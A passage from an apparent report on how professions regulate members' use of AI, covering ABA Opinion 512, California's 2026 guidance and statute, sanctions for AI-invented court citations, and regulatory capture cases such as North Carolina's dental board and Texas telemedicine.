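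In California the legislature moved faster than the profession. In August 2025 the state's supreme court told the State Bar to consider moving its 2023 guidance into the comments on the professional rules. According to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the bar's ethics committee approved draft comments on six rules in March 2026, revised three of them after a first consultation and opened a second, which ran until 6 August. The drafts still need the court's approval. Meanwhile, the governor signed a statute on lawyers' use of generative AI on 30 September.

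California's statute, as reproduced on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 574*, 2026), bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI. They must take reasonable steps to verify what it produces and tell the court when they have used it for a document they submit. Under the state's usual timetable, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, 49 months after ChatGPT's launch.

Florida and California together have only about a fifth of American lawyers. Unless enough other states have adopted their own rules, the binding lag for the whole profession has passed 48 months and is still growing. Comment 8 does not count as an AI rule here because it refers to "relevant technology" without mentioning AI.

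### What Opinion 512 asks of a lawyer

The ABA's ethics committee presented Opinion 512 as an application of existing rules, starting with competence. A lawyer needs a "reasonable understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the particular tool but doesn't have to become an expert. The lawyer may study the tool, take a course or rely on somebody who knows it, but has to keep up as the tool changes.

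How much checking the output needs depends on the tool and the task. The committee gives the example of a tool that summarises a large set of contracts. A lawyer who has checked its summaries of a smaller batch against the contracts and found them accurate need not read all the rest. But lawyers may not rely on AI alone to advise a client or negotiate a claim.

The rule on confidentiality is stricter. Before entering anything about a case, a lawyer must consider who else might see it, inside or outside the firm. If the tool learns from what its users type, the client must first give informed consent, and a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers should also read the tool's terms of use and privacy policy, or ask somebody who understands them.

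Lawyers do not always have to tell clients that they are using AI, but they must if the client asks, if they need the client's consent to enter confidential information, or if the output will influence a significant decision in the case. Their duty of candour to the court requires them to check citations, correct errors and follow any local rule on disclosing AI use. Managers must set a clear policy on AI, train their staff and choose outside suppliers carefully.

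The advice on fees is the most concrete. A lawyer who spends 15 minutes instructing a tool to draft a document may bill for those minutes and for time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. Charging the usual flat fee for work that AI has made much faster may be unreasonable. Lawyers normally cannot charge a client for time spent learning to use AI in general.

A lawyer could act on the advice about consent and fees immediately, but "reasonable understanding" is harder to apply. Later texts from other bodies define it more closely. The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says lawyers should understand a system's data sources, capabilities, limits and risks before using it for clients. Surveyors must have at least a basic understanding of the types of AI and how they fail, the risks of wrong output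 and bias, and what happens to data. Neither body explains how it would test that knowledge.

### From chatbots to agents

Opinion 512 and the early state guidance fit a lawyer who types a request, reads the answer and decides what to do with it. An AI *agent*, by contrast, carries out a task in many steps, choosing tools and taking actions, and may finish before anyone has checked its work. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could operate websites. The State Bar of California lists preparing discovery responses and handling the intake of new clients among the tasks agents can do for lawyers.

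Most of Opinion 512 still applies to agents. An agent that gives clients legal advice on its own would breach the committee's limits. The advice on fees also holds, since the time an agent spends working does not add to the lawyer's own hours.

The advice on checking output has aged worse. Testing a tool on a batch of contracts shows whether its summaries are accurate, but not whether an agent will email the wrong person while producing one. By the time a lawyer reviews the summary, the email has been sent. The advice on confidentiality has a similar gap. Opinion 512 concentrates on what lawyers enter into a tool, but an agent connected to a firm's email and files can fetch confidential material that nobody chose to give it.

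California's 2026 revision addresses both problems. In *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) called the section on agents the revision's most substantive addition. Lawyers must find out when an agent can act without a prompt and what data it can reach. They must limit its access to the firm's systems, and they may not let it send client information outside the firm without safeguards and human review. An agent may never file a document or communicate with a court by itself. Because suppliers update their models, lawyers must also reassess a system from time to time.

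The committee also placed the duty to supervise "technological agents" under competence, because the rules on supervision are about people, such as junior lawyers and paralegals. Lawyers must oversee a system more closely when it has more autonomy.

In 2023, the State Bar promised that its guidance would be a "living document", updated periodically as the technology developed. It replaced the text 30 months later, and only after the state's supreme court had written to ask about agents. If the 2023 guidance became out of date when Operator was released, the State Bar took about 16 months to revise it, including about nine after the court's letter. This is far shorter than the eight years between telemedicine policies or the 18 years between the ABA's positions on encryption, but agents also developed much faster than email did. The court had also asked the bar to consider covering agents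 in the comments on the rules themselves, but the State Bar's summary of its draft comments does not mention them.

English bodies responded to agents unevenly. The Bar Council reviewed its note in November 2025, after 22 months, and Hogan Lovells' *Bar Council's updated AI guidance* describes the result as an evolution rather than a rewrite. The Bar Standards Board put agents in its high-risk category in May 2026, also about 16 months after Operator, and told barristers to approach them with "absolute caution". According to Legal Cheek, a legal news site, that category also includes drafting and other text generation, while spelling checks on non-sensitive documents are among the safest uses. The Board's warning is less useful than California's ban on letting an agent file documents, because barristers must still work out which tasks an agent may do.

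The SRA's notice does not mention agents, although it came out three months later. It deals with invented citations and with confidential information in AI tools, two problems the SRA had already encountered. The Bar Standards Board likewise cited recent cases of misuse as a reason for issuing guidance. This suggests that English regulators respond more to complaints and court judgments than to new capabilities. The California court did better, since its letter asked about "recent or upcoming" developments.

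Pullinger and Rowlands took another approach to keeping rules from going out of date. Their standard for surveyors covers conduct rather than the technical details of particular systems, and it leaves much of the updating to firms, through quarterly risk reviews and a review date for each tool. If a firm's software gained the ability to write to clients, a firm that does its reviews properly should notice at the next one, even if RICS had published nothing. The standard also applies to "outputs" that influence a service, a term that fits a summary or a valuation better than an action such as sending an email. In later writing that touches on agents, RICS repeats that surveyors must use their judgement to frame the work at the start and take responsibility for the result at the end, but an agent can do a good deal in between.

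### Were the general duties enough?

Many lawyers think the regulators had little to add to existing duties. Spencer West's *The BSB's new AI guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, stresses that the Bar Standards Board only applied duties that barristers already owed. Indisputably's *California's Proposed Ethics Rules Emphasize Duty to Avoid AI Hallucinations* finds nothing in the draft comments that should surprise a careful lawyer. The Bar Council went further in April 2026, agreeing that the courts needed no new rules on lawyers' use of AI.

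The record gives this view some support. Committees on both sides of the Atlantic told lawyers to check the output, protect confidential information and take responsibility for the work. California's 2026 revision expanded its 2023 guidance without reversing the main conclusions. South Carolina's bar, by contrast, reversed its position on email within two years. Defenders of this view can also argue that more detailed guidance in 2023 would have described chatbots that soon changed.

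The case against the professional bodies is that members needed more than a reminder of duties they already knew. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* raised that question about California's statute and noted that legislators were "not writing on a blank slate". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for legislators, pointed to "a steady stream of cases" of lawyers and judges relying carelessly on AI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a lawyer who files an invented case has broken a duty everybody understood, and more guidance might not have helped.

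Some evidence from small firms suggests that practitioners were unsure what to do. New Law Journal's *Small firms call for tech clarity as AI looms* (2025) reports SRA research in which only 12 percent of small firms had tried generative AI, and firms described a maze of jargon, costs and compliance fears. But they also complained about confusing prices and poor integration with other software, which no regulator's guidance would have fixed.

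Disclosure is a better test, because lawyers cannot work out from a general duty of candour whether they must tell a judge that they used AI. Courts in Florida's judicial circuits had issued differing orders on the point, which the state's supreme court replaced in June 2026 with a statewide rule that requires accurate citations instead of disclosure. In September 2026 California's legislature took the opposite approach and required lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI for every document they prepare with it and submit to a court.

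Late guidance was not always accurate either. In its notice, the SRA quotes a tribunal's remark that putting client letters into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places them on the internet in the public domain. ChatGPT is not open source, and typing a letter into it does not publish the letter, although the provider may store it or use it for training. The SRA describes those risks correctly a few lines later, but it repeats the tribunal's mistake without comment, much as the bar committees of the 1990s repeated one another's account of how email travels.

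A new law can make detailed guidance out of date even when the technology has not changed. The California State Bar's guidance of May 2026 allows a lawyer to enter confidential information into a risky AI system if the client gives informed consent. The statute signed that September bars lawyers from entering such information into any system unless access is limited to people whom the lawyer has authorised and who must keep it confidential. It makes no exception for client consent. From January 2027, a lawyer who follows the State Bar's newest advice on consent could therefore be breaking the law.

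## Do competence duties change what practitioners do, and who enforces them?

Most professional work happens in private, so outsiders rarely learn whether a rule has changed it. Court filings are an exception, because anybody can look up the cases a lawyer cites. Since 2023, judges in many countries have caught lawyers citing cases invented by AI tools. The duty to check citations is old and clear, and professional bodies began repeating it in AI guidance in late 2023, so this is where a competence duty should be most likely to change conduct.

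### Mata and Ayinde

The first widely reported case was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline in New York. In March 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that the airline's lawyers could not find, because ChatGPT had invented them. When the judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce the decisions, one lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise them and handed in the result. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 on 22 June 2023, less than four months after the filing.

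In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court considered two cases together. In one, a barrister still in training cited five nonexistent cases for a homeless man. The council's solicitor queried them on 4 February 2025. Two months later, a judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each, and had both referred to their regulators. She denied using AI. In the other case, a claim for £89.4 million, a solicitor relied on research his client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to the judge hearing the application.

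The High Court found "no shortage of professional guidance" on these risks, and quoted warnings that the Bar Council and both regulators had published by January 2024. It concluded that guidance "on its own is insufficient" and asked the professional bodies to urgently consider what else to do. The judges could not easily tell how many lawyers the guidance had made more careful, because careful lawyers do not come before them over such matters.

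### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has kept a public database of such cases since April 2025. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few where the use of AI was only alleged. Charlotin warns that it does not track fake citations more broadly. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025), and had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

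Quarterly case numbers have started to fall. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. In October, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) still described the cases as growing, but it relied on the running total, which can only go up.

Part of the fall comes from delay in finding cases. The database held 806 cases in mid-January 2026. Robert's figures imply that it now holds about 944 from before 2026, so Charlotin must have added at least 138 of those later. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way, so the 19 percent drop between the first and third quarters may shrink, and the fourth-quarter figure means little yet.

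Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. In Britain the proportion of lawyers is smaller still. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, puts 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected cases down to people without a lawyer and 18 to lawyers or their firms. Professional duties bind only the lawyers, so the American lawyer entries are the better test:

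| Year | US entries involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to about 10 October | 361 |

The American Bar Association issued Opinion 512 in July 2024, and the number of cases rose almost fifteenfold the next year. It is unclear whether the guidance failed, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI in either year. The rate of detected errors per AI-drafted filing would have risen by about half if lawyers drafted 10 times as many in 2025 as in 2024, but halved if they drafted 30 times as many. There are also few offenders, since 361 cases among about 1.3 million US lawyers come to fewer than 3 per 10,000. Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, "all things considered".

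Better detection also raises the count. eDiscovery Today doubts that this explains much of the increase, because a better search should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But the database lists court decisions, so if nobody noticed an invented case in 2023, no judge wrote about it and no later search will find it. Some bad citations go unnoticed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, ran an AI checker on briefs filed in state supreme courts before language models existed and found several errors.

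Charlotin largely credits the recent decline to better AI models and tools. Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement up to late 2025 when they gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented citations fell from about 25 percent in early models to 1.23 percent in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1. Their experiment ended before the 2026 models, so it doesn't test his explanation for this year's decline. If he is right, the decline is weak evidence that competence duties change what lawyers do, since lawyers could be checking no more than before and receiving fewer invented cases.

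### Who punished the lawyers

Judges imposed most of the penalties. *When AI gets lawyers in trouble* (Ham, 2026) reported that of the 806 cases listed in mid-January 2026, 312 involved lawyers, at least 186 led to monetary sanctions and 70 to a referral to a regulator. A referral only starts a disciplinary case, and many such cases end without a penalty.

Fines are typically small. Vaquill found monetary amounts in 158 of the 587 entries for American lawyers, with a median of $3,000. These amounts include both fines and orders to pay the other side's fees, and most of the largest are fee orders. The database flags 116 of the 587 entries as involving a professional sanction.

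| Who acted | Case | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Federal court, New York | *Mata*, June 2023 | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm |
| Colorado's disciplinary judge | *Crabill*, November 2023 | Suspension for a year and a day, 90 days of it served |
| High Court, England | *Ayinde*, 2025 | £2,000 each for the barrister and the law centre, and referrals |
| Federal court, Oregon | *Couvrette*, December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204, of which $94,704 was the other side's fees |
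| State Bar Court of California | A lawyer in a wage claim, April 2026 | One-year suspension, 30 days of it served, and $1,000 |
| Federal appeals court, San Francisco | *Lnu*, June 2026 | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
| Law Society Tribunal, Ontario | A family lawyer, July 2026 | Six-month suspension and CA$10,000 in costs |

Most of the American rows come from Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), a list of 19 cases skewed towards severe outcomes. Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse* describes the California suspension, and the Law Society of Ireland's *Canadian lawyer ‘misled court on AI use’* (2026) describes the Ontario one.

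Judges can act quickly because the filing and the lawyer are already before them and they have the power to fine. They can act within two to four months, as in *Mata* and *Ayinde*, although an Oregon appeal took longer. The opposing lawyer pointed out the fake citations in April 2025, and the court fined their author $10,000 in March 2026.

A judge can bar a lawyer from one court but usually cannot take away the lawyer's licence. In an Alabama case described in UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*, the court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in fees. It then had to refer the matter to the state bar, recommending that the bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

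Professional bodies followed, some fairly quickly. Colorado's suspension came within a year of ChatGPT's release. In California, disciplinary cases became numerous only in 2026. *Calif. Atty Agrees To Discipline From State Bar Over AI Errors* (Konnath, 2026) reports that one lawyer accepted a finding of having "recklessly and with gross negligence failed to perform legal services with competence". In England, the SRA's investigations also cover supervision and confidentiality, according to the Law Gazette, and some were still open when the SRA published its warning notice in August 2026.

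Courts imposed many of the heavier penalties for what the lawyer did after somebody spotted the error. Crabill falsely blamed an intern. In *Lnu*, a lawyer told the court three times that the firm had not used AI, then said it might have. The judges tied the suspension to this "repeated failure of candor". In another appeal, the court wrote that a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have received a lighter penalty. Lawyers who read these orders learn to admit errors quickly but may learn less about checking their drafts.

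Courts have begun to sanction supervisors too. In April 2026 a California magistrate judge fined a lawyer $1,001, mainly for failing to oversee a colleague who had filed invented citations. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes such a fine as rare. Fining supervisors may do more to change practice than another fine for the person who typed the prompt, because supervisors decide whether a firm has any routine for checking citations.

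Several courts doubt that their own fines deter. One wrote in March 2026 that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate". Liu and colleagues call sanctions reactive and unevenly applied, and note that lawyers often say they lacked time to check. A lawyer weighing an hour of checking against a small chance of a $3,000 fine may well skip the check.

### Do codes and courses work?

A code could also work without sanctions, by influencing people who never come before a judge. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical dilemmas in software work, and told only some participants to consider the ACM's code when deciding. They found no observable difference between the two groups' answers.

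People sometimes overstate this result. Participants answered questions about imagined situations, with no employer pressing them and no penalty for a bad answer. They saw the code once, during a survey, while a lawyer studies professional rules for an exam and works under them for decades. With 168 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect. Still, it is evidence against the idea that showing people a code just before they decide will change what they choose.

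The study was modelled on an earlier experiment in behavioural ethics. Research on other workplaces has found similar results. Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño pooled three decades of studies in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010). After they controlled for other features of the workplace, having a code had no detectable effect on unethical choices, but enforcing one was associated with fewer of them. Much of this research relied on surveys, so the enforcement result could partly be because employers that enforce their codes are also better run in other ways.

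Compulsory training is the usual next step when a code seems too weak. The best evidence on whether training changes practice comes from medicine. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (Forsetlund et al., 2009) reviewed 81 trials involving more than 11,000 health professionals. Attending educational meetings typically raised compliance with the desired practice by about 6 percentage points, and by less for complex behaviour. These trials tested courses with specific aims, whereas a rule that requires a number of hours lets professionals choose courses that may have little to do with their weaknesses.

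Regulators disagree on whether to require a set number of training hours. The SRA stopped requiring solicitors to complete 16 hours a year in 2016 and left them to judge their own training needs. In April 2026 it consulted on requiring every solicitor to record how they review and address those needs, according to its *News archive*. Florida has required lawyers to take three hours of technology training every three years since 2017. Even so, a Florida federal court awarded $85,568 in fees in 2025, one of the largest American awards in Charlotin's database. A single case proves little, and comparing Florida's rate of such cases with those of similar states would be more useful.

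American judges now order training as a punishment, from one hour on generative AI in a Texas case to four hours of continuing education for the California supervisor. This training may help the people who receive it. Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that courses open to everyone have not stopped AI-tainted filings. Nobody knows how many more there would have been without those courses.

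### From complaint to sanction

Disciplinary systems differ in detail, but most follow a similar sequence. For solicitors in England and Wales, it works roughly as follows.

1. A client, judge, opponent or colleague reports a concern, or the solicitor does so. The law firm Pinsent Masons referred itself after AI errors in its references and again in its letter of explanation, according to Chambers' *What are the risks of using AI for law firms*.
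2. The SRA's assessment team screens the report. It closes those that could not amount to misconduct and redirects complaints about poor service to the Legal Ombudsman.
3. Investigators collect documents and ask the solicitor to respond.
4. The SRA closes the case, agrees an outcome, imposes a limited penalty itself or brings charges before the independent Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal.
5. The tribunal hears the evidence and can reprimand, fine, suspend or strike off the solicitor, who can appeal to the High Court.

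California's lawyers face a similar process, in which the State Bar's prosecutors bring charges before a separate State Bar Court. In the State Bar of California's *Notice of Disciplinary Charges* (2026), prosecutors accuse a lawyer in a personal injury case of a lack of diligence and of misrepresentation. He has not yet had a hearing. Many cases end instead with a *stipulation*, an agreed statement of facts and penalty that the court approves. The lawyer in the wage claim agreed to one. She had practised for 14 years without discipline and was caring for her ill father, which counted in her favour, but she had not been open with the federal judge about the errors.

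The SRA screens out most misconduct reports without an investigation. Between November 2023 and April 2024, it reviewed 5,654 reports and sent 937 of them, or 17 percent, for investigation. Two years later, the half-year total had risen by 58 percent to 8,955. If reports arrived at that rate all year, the year's 42 reports about AI would be roughly 1 in 400 of the total. The SRA had 1,844 investigations open at the time, in a profession of more than 180,000 solicitors and 9,000 firms. Several reports can concern the same person, so the number of reports is not the number of solicitors accused.

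In American medicine, serious sanctions are rarer still, and their frequency depends heavily on the state. The consumer group Public Citizen compared rates of serious disciplinary actions, such as suspensions and revocations, for 2017 to 2019. Kentucky's medical board took about 2.3 a year for every 1,000 doctors, and the District of Columbia's took about 0.3. Doctors' conduct is unlikely to differ eightfold between the two, so much of the difference must come from how the boards work. A doctor's risk of serious discipline for breaching the same duty of competence can therefore depend on where the doctor practices.

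### Harms that nobody reports

A system driven by complaints depends on somebody noticing the harm, recognising it as a professional's fault and reporting it. Invented citations meet these conditions unusually well because, in a lawsuit, an opponent gains by finding the error and a judge has to read the brief. No opponent or judge checks a will, a contract summary or a letter of advice. If an AI tool leaves an important clause out of a will, the family may find out only after the client's death, or never. The SRA's warning notice lists inaccurate advice to clients among the harms of misused AI, but clients usually lack the expertise to recognise it, a problem that British Columbia's legislators described in 1886.

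Even people who notice a problem do not always report it. The barrister in *Ayinde* had also cited nonexistent cases before a county court. Another barrister, standing in for her, pointed them out to the judge. The judge accepted assurances from the *Ayinde* barrister and her head of chambers and did not refer her to the regulator. The incident became public only because of *Ayinde*.

Malpractice claims have much the same weakness. A client who sues must usually prove that the lawyer was less careful than a reasonable practitioner and that this caused a loss. In the United States, a lawyer's breach of a professional rule can serve as evidence, but it does not by itself entitle the client to damages. If the lawyer lost a lawsuit, the client generally has to show that a competent lawyer would have won it. In *Couvrette*, the judge permanently dismissed the claims because of the fake citations,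 so to recover the loss the client would have to persuade a second court that those claims would have succeeded.

Insurers have a reason to look earlier, because they pay when such claims succeed. They can ask about AI tools before renewing a policy, charge careless firms more or exclude certain uses, much as Marchant proposed. Their influence is greatest where cover is compulsory, as it is for English law firms. Most American states do not require lawyers to carry malpractice insurance, although Oregon and Idaho do. Policies also commonly exclude fines, so a judge's $3,000 penalty costs the insurer nothing. There is little public evidence so far that insurers have changed how professionals use AI, but they negotiate in private, so any effect would be hard to see.

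In a practice review, an examiner selects a professional, often at random, and looks at real files, so nobody has to notice a problem first. In 2026 the State Bar of California began notifying 400 randomly selected lawyers that they must undergo a review of the previous year's records for their trust accounts, which hold clients' money. California has roughly 200,000 active lawyers, so the chance of selection is about 1 in 500, but a lawyer cannot avoid selection by hiding problems from clients.

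Auditing has the most extensive inspections. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a regulator created by the US Congress in 2002, has inspected the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Few of these failures would have produced a complaint, because the company that pays for an audit wants a clean report and investors cannot see the auditor's files.

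Inspectors need records to check, and could start with the RICS standard's register of AI systems. Software could help check court filings. Liu and colleagues built a test set of 1,300 excerpts, most of them from real appeal briefs, and planted errors in many of the excerpts. An agent running GPT-5, since overtaken by stronger models, caught 84.4 percent of the errors. Judging from its other scores, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false, so a person would still have to check each one. It missed almost half of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers.

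A bar association could run such a checker on a random sample of filings each month without waiting for a complaint. This would find careless lawyers whom no opponent had caught, and it would measure the error rate per filing, which Charlotin's database cannot provide. The association still could not check letters of advice and wills unless its inspectors also had the power to open a firm's confidential files.

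## When has self-regulation protected members instead of the public?

A bar association that inspected wills and letters of advice would find more careless lawyers, but its own members would have to pay for the inspections and submit to them. Members usually fund a professional body, fill its committees and supply the expertise behind its rules. If the body also controls who can do the work, members earn more when it keeps competitors out. They therefore have the means and a motive to run the body for their own benefit. *Capture* occurs when the body's rules or their enforcement serve members at the public's expense.

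### Stigler and his critics

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. If an industry asked the government for cash, newcomers would arrive to share it, whereas limits on entry keep the gains for existing members. Stigler therefore predicted that every occupation with enough political power would try to control entry. Licensing is an effective way to do so because practising without a licence is a crime. Members gain enough from the restriction to campaign for it, while each customer loses too little to fight it.

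Stigler's evidence only weakly supported his thesis. For 11 occupations, from barbers to physicians, he tested whether states introduced licensing earlier where the occupation was larger or more concentrated in cities. Nine of the 22 estimated effects were statistically significant, all in the direction he expected, but he called the results "not robust". Veterinarians fitted the theory better. Their customers, livestock farmers, were a well-defined group that could organise, and states with more livestock licensed vets later. None of these tests measured whether licensing raised prices or protected anybody. A fiftieth-anniversary reassessment on the website ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses but still considers it worth reading.

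Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that Stigler and his followers inferred a regulation's purpose from its effects. Almost every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some. Carpenter and Moss want a claim of capture to include an account of the public interest that evidence could disprove, and to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. It must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. They accept that requiring proof of intent may leave some capture undetected, but think observers diagnose capture too often.

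Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new regulator. Under *weak capture*, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains on balance. For example, a weakly captured licensing board could keep incompetent dentists out of practice but also drive away harmless competitors. Carpenter and Moss expect weak capture to be fairly common, which is a reason to try repairing regulators before abolishing them.

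Their standard was meant for government agencies, where a researcher has to trace influence from an industry to an official. Regulators on a professional board often belong to the industry, so the industry's actions are easy to trace. The regulators' motives are harder to establish, since a dentist can sincerely believe that only dentists can do the work safely and also profit from that belief.

### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

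Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By about 2003, salons and mall kiosks were offering the service for much less, and dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners, which licenses them. Few of the complaints warned of harm to consumers, and most were about the low prices, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Exam'rs v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2015).

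The board had the features that make capture likely. Practising dentists held six of its eight seats, and the state's other dentists elected them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, brought the case against the board. The FTC's *Brief for the Respondent* points out that dues and fees from licensees were the board's only funding. At least eight of the ten dentists who served on the board during the dispute whitened teeth in their own practices, and some earned tens of thousands of dollars from it.

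The board had no power to give orders to non-dentists. It could have asked a state court to stop them or proposed a rule for an independent commission to review. Instead, starting in 2006, it sent at least 47 letters on official letterhead telling whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop. Many warned that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. The board also wrote to mall operators, advising them to consider expelling the whitening kiosks. The non-dentists left the market. The board had acted about three years after they arrived, aквicker response than the ABA's first opinion on email, and its letters had far more effect than that opinion.

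In December 2011, the FTC ruled that the board had broken competition law, raising prices and reducing choice (FTC, 2011). It rejected the board's argument about public safety. The board had started sending letters two years before it received any report of a non-dentist injuring a customer, and it received only a handful of such reports in total. The FTC read the evidence as showing that whitening by non-dentists was "a safe cosmetic procedure".

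The board's defenders had a reasonable argument, but no disinterested official in North Carolina reviewed the board's letters, and even its own consumer member took no part in the inquiry. State law defines dentistry to include removing stains from teeth. Legislators in several other states made their decisions openly, passing laws that specifically restrict whitening by non-dentists. After an earlier ruling against the board, its lawyer told a dental news site that "self-serving teeth-whitening industry representatives" had goaded the FTC into acting, as reported in *FTC judge rules that NC dental board acted illegally*. The entrants did have money at stake, as the dentists did.

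This case comes close to meeting all three of Carpenter and Moss's conditions. The FTC's model of the public interest was based on price, choice and safety, and evidence of injuries could have overturned it. The board's letters drove non-dentists out of the market. On intent, the board's chief operations officer described the board as "going forth to do battle" with non-dentists. But nobody showed that patients would be better off if dentists weren't licensed at all, so this was weak capture at most.

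State agencies are normally immune from federal competition law, but the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in February 2015 that this board was not, as ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board* reports. A board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is immune only if the state has clearly chosen to restrict competition and actively supervises what the board does. The ruling gave outsiders a way to challenge such boards, but that way is slow, as the ruling came nine years after the first letters.

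### Telemedicine in Texas

The dispute in Texas began in June 2011, when the state's medical board wrote to Teladoc, a company whose doctors treat patients by telephone. The board told the company that its doctors could not prescribe drugs without first seeing the patient face to face. A state appeal court found that, by sending the letter, the board had effectively rewritten its own rule without following the proper procedure. In January 2015 the board adopted the requirement as an emergency rule. Another state judge blocked it, and that April the board passed a permanent version.

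Teladoc then sued the Texas Medical Board in federal court under competition law. In *Teladoc, Inc., et al. v. Texas Medical Board, et al* (2015), Judge Robert Pitman of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas stopped the rule five days before it was due to take effect. A Teladoc consultation typically cost $40, compared with an average of $145 for a doctor's visit and $1,957 for an emergency room visit. About half of Teladoc's patients had no regular doctor.

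The board's only justification was better care. It gave examples of telephone misdiagnosis, including a patient who received ear drops for a sinus infection, but Pitman considered this evidence anecdotal. The board also cited a California study as finding that telephone consultations could lead to misdiagnosis and more follow-up care. Ateev Mehrotra, who co-wrote the study, told the court that the board had presented hypotheses from the introduction as results. The study found follow-up care after 6 percent of Teladoc calls, 13 percent of office visits and 20 percent of emergency room visits. These rates do not prove that telephone care was as good, because people who go to an emergency room are likely to be sicker.

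Later research gives the board a little more support. *Outpatient antibiotic prescribing for common infections via telemedicine versus face-to-face visits* pooled six studies of upper respiratory infections, for which antibiotics are often useless. Doctors prescribed them in 39.9 percent of telemedicine visits and 29.2 percent of in-person visits, but results varied across the studies. *Primary Care Telemedicine vs In-Person Antibiotic Prescribing for Pediatric Respiratory Tract Infections* found the opposite pattern in children's primary care, with antibiotics prescribed in 34.6 percent of telemedicine visits and 46.8 percent of in-person visits.

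The type of provider may explain some of this. *Antibiotic Receipt for Pediatric Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care vs Direct-to-Consumer Vendors* (Wittman, Hoberman and colleagues, 2024) covered 27,686 children whom doctors had treated remotely. Children who used commercial telemedicine companies were more likely to receive antibiotics, and to need a follow-up visit within two weeks, than those whose visits were with primary care practitioners. Mehrotra, who had corrected the Texas board's account of his earlier study, was a co-author. The board's rule made a similar distinction by letting doctors prescribe by telephone to patients they had already examined. But it would also have cut off patients with no regular doctor, and unnecessary antibiotics for some of them are a weak reason to deny the rest a $40 consultation.

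By Carpenter and Moss's test, capture in Texas is plausible but unproven. Doctors held most of the board's seats, and the rule would have kept out a cheaper competitor. But no remark about doing battle came to light, and the board had at least some examples of harm. Pitman's order was also preliminary, and for that hearing the board neither claimed immunity nor denied that its members had conspired. It later claimed immunity and lost. Wagner and Fundakowski explain in *Another Setback for State Regulatory Boards* that the court followed the dental board ruling, which requires a supervisor with power to "veto or modify particular decisions".

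In 2015 Teladoc also hired more than a dozen lobbyists to seek a law overriding the board, but without success, The Texas Tribune reported. Texas passed such a law in 2017. It lets doctors establish a relationship with a patient remotely and bars the board from setting a higher standard of care for telemedicine than for in-person visits. The FTC closed a separate investigation of the board that June (*Statement of the Federal Trade Commission*, 2017). Teladoc dropped its lawsuit in November (Perlman, *Teladoc Drops Antitrust Suit Against Texas Med Board*, 2017), more than six years after the board's first letter.

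### American audit after Enron

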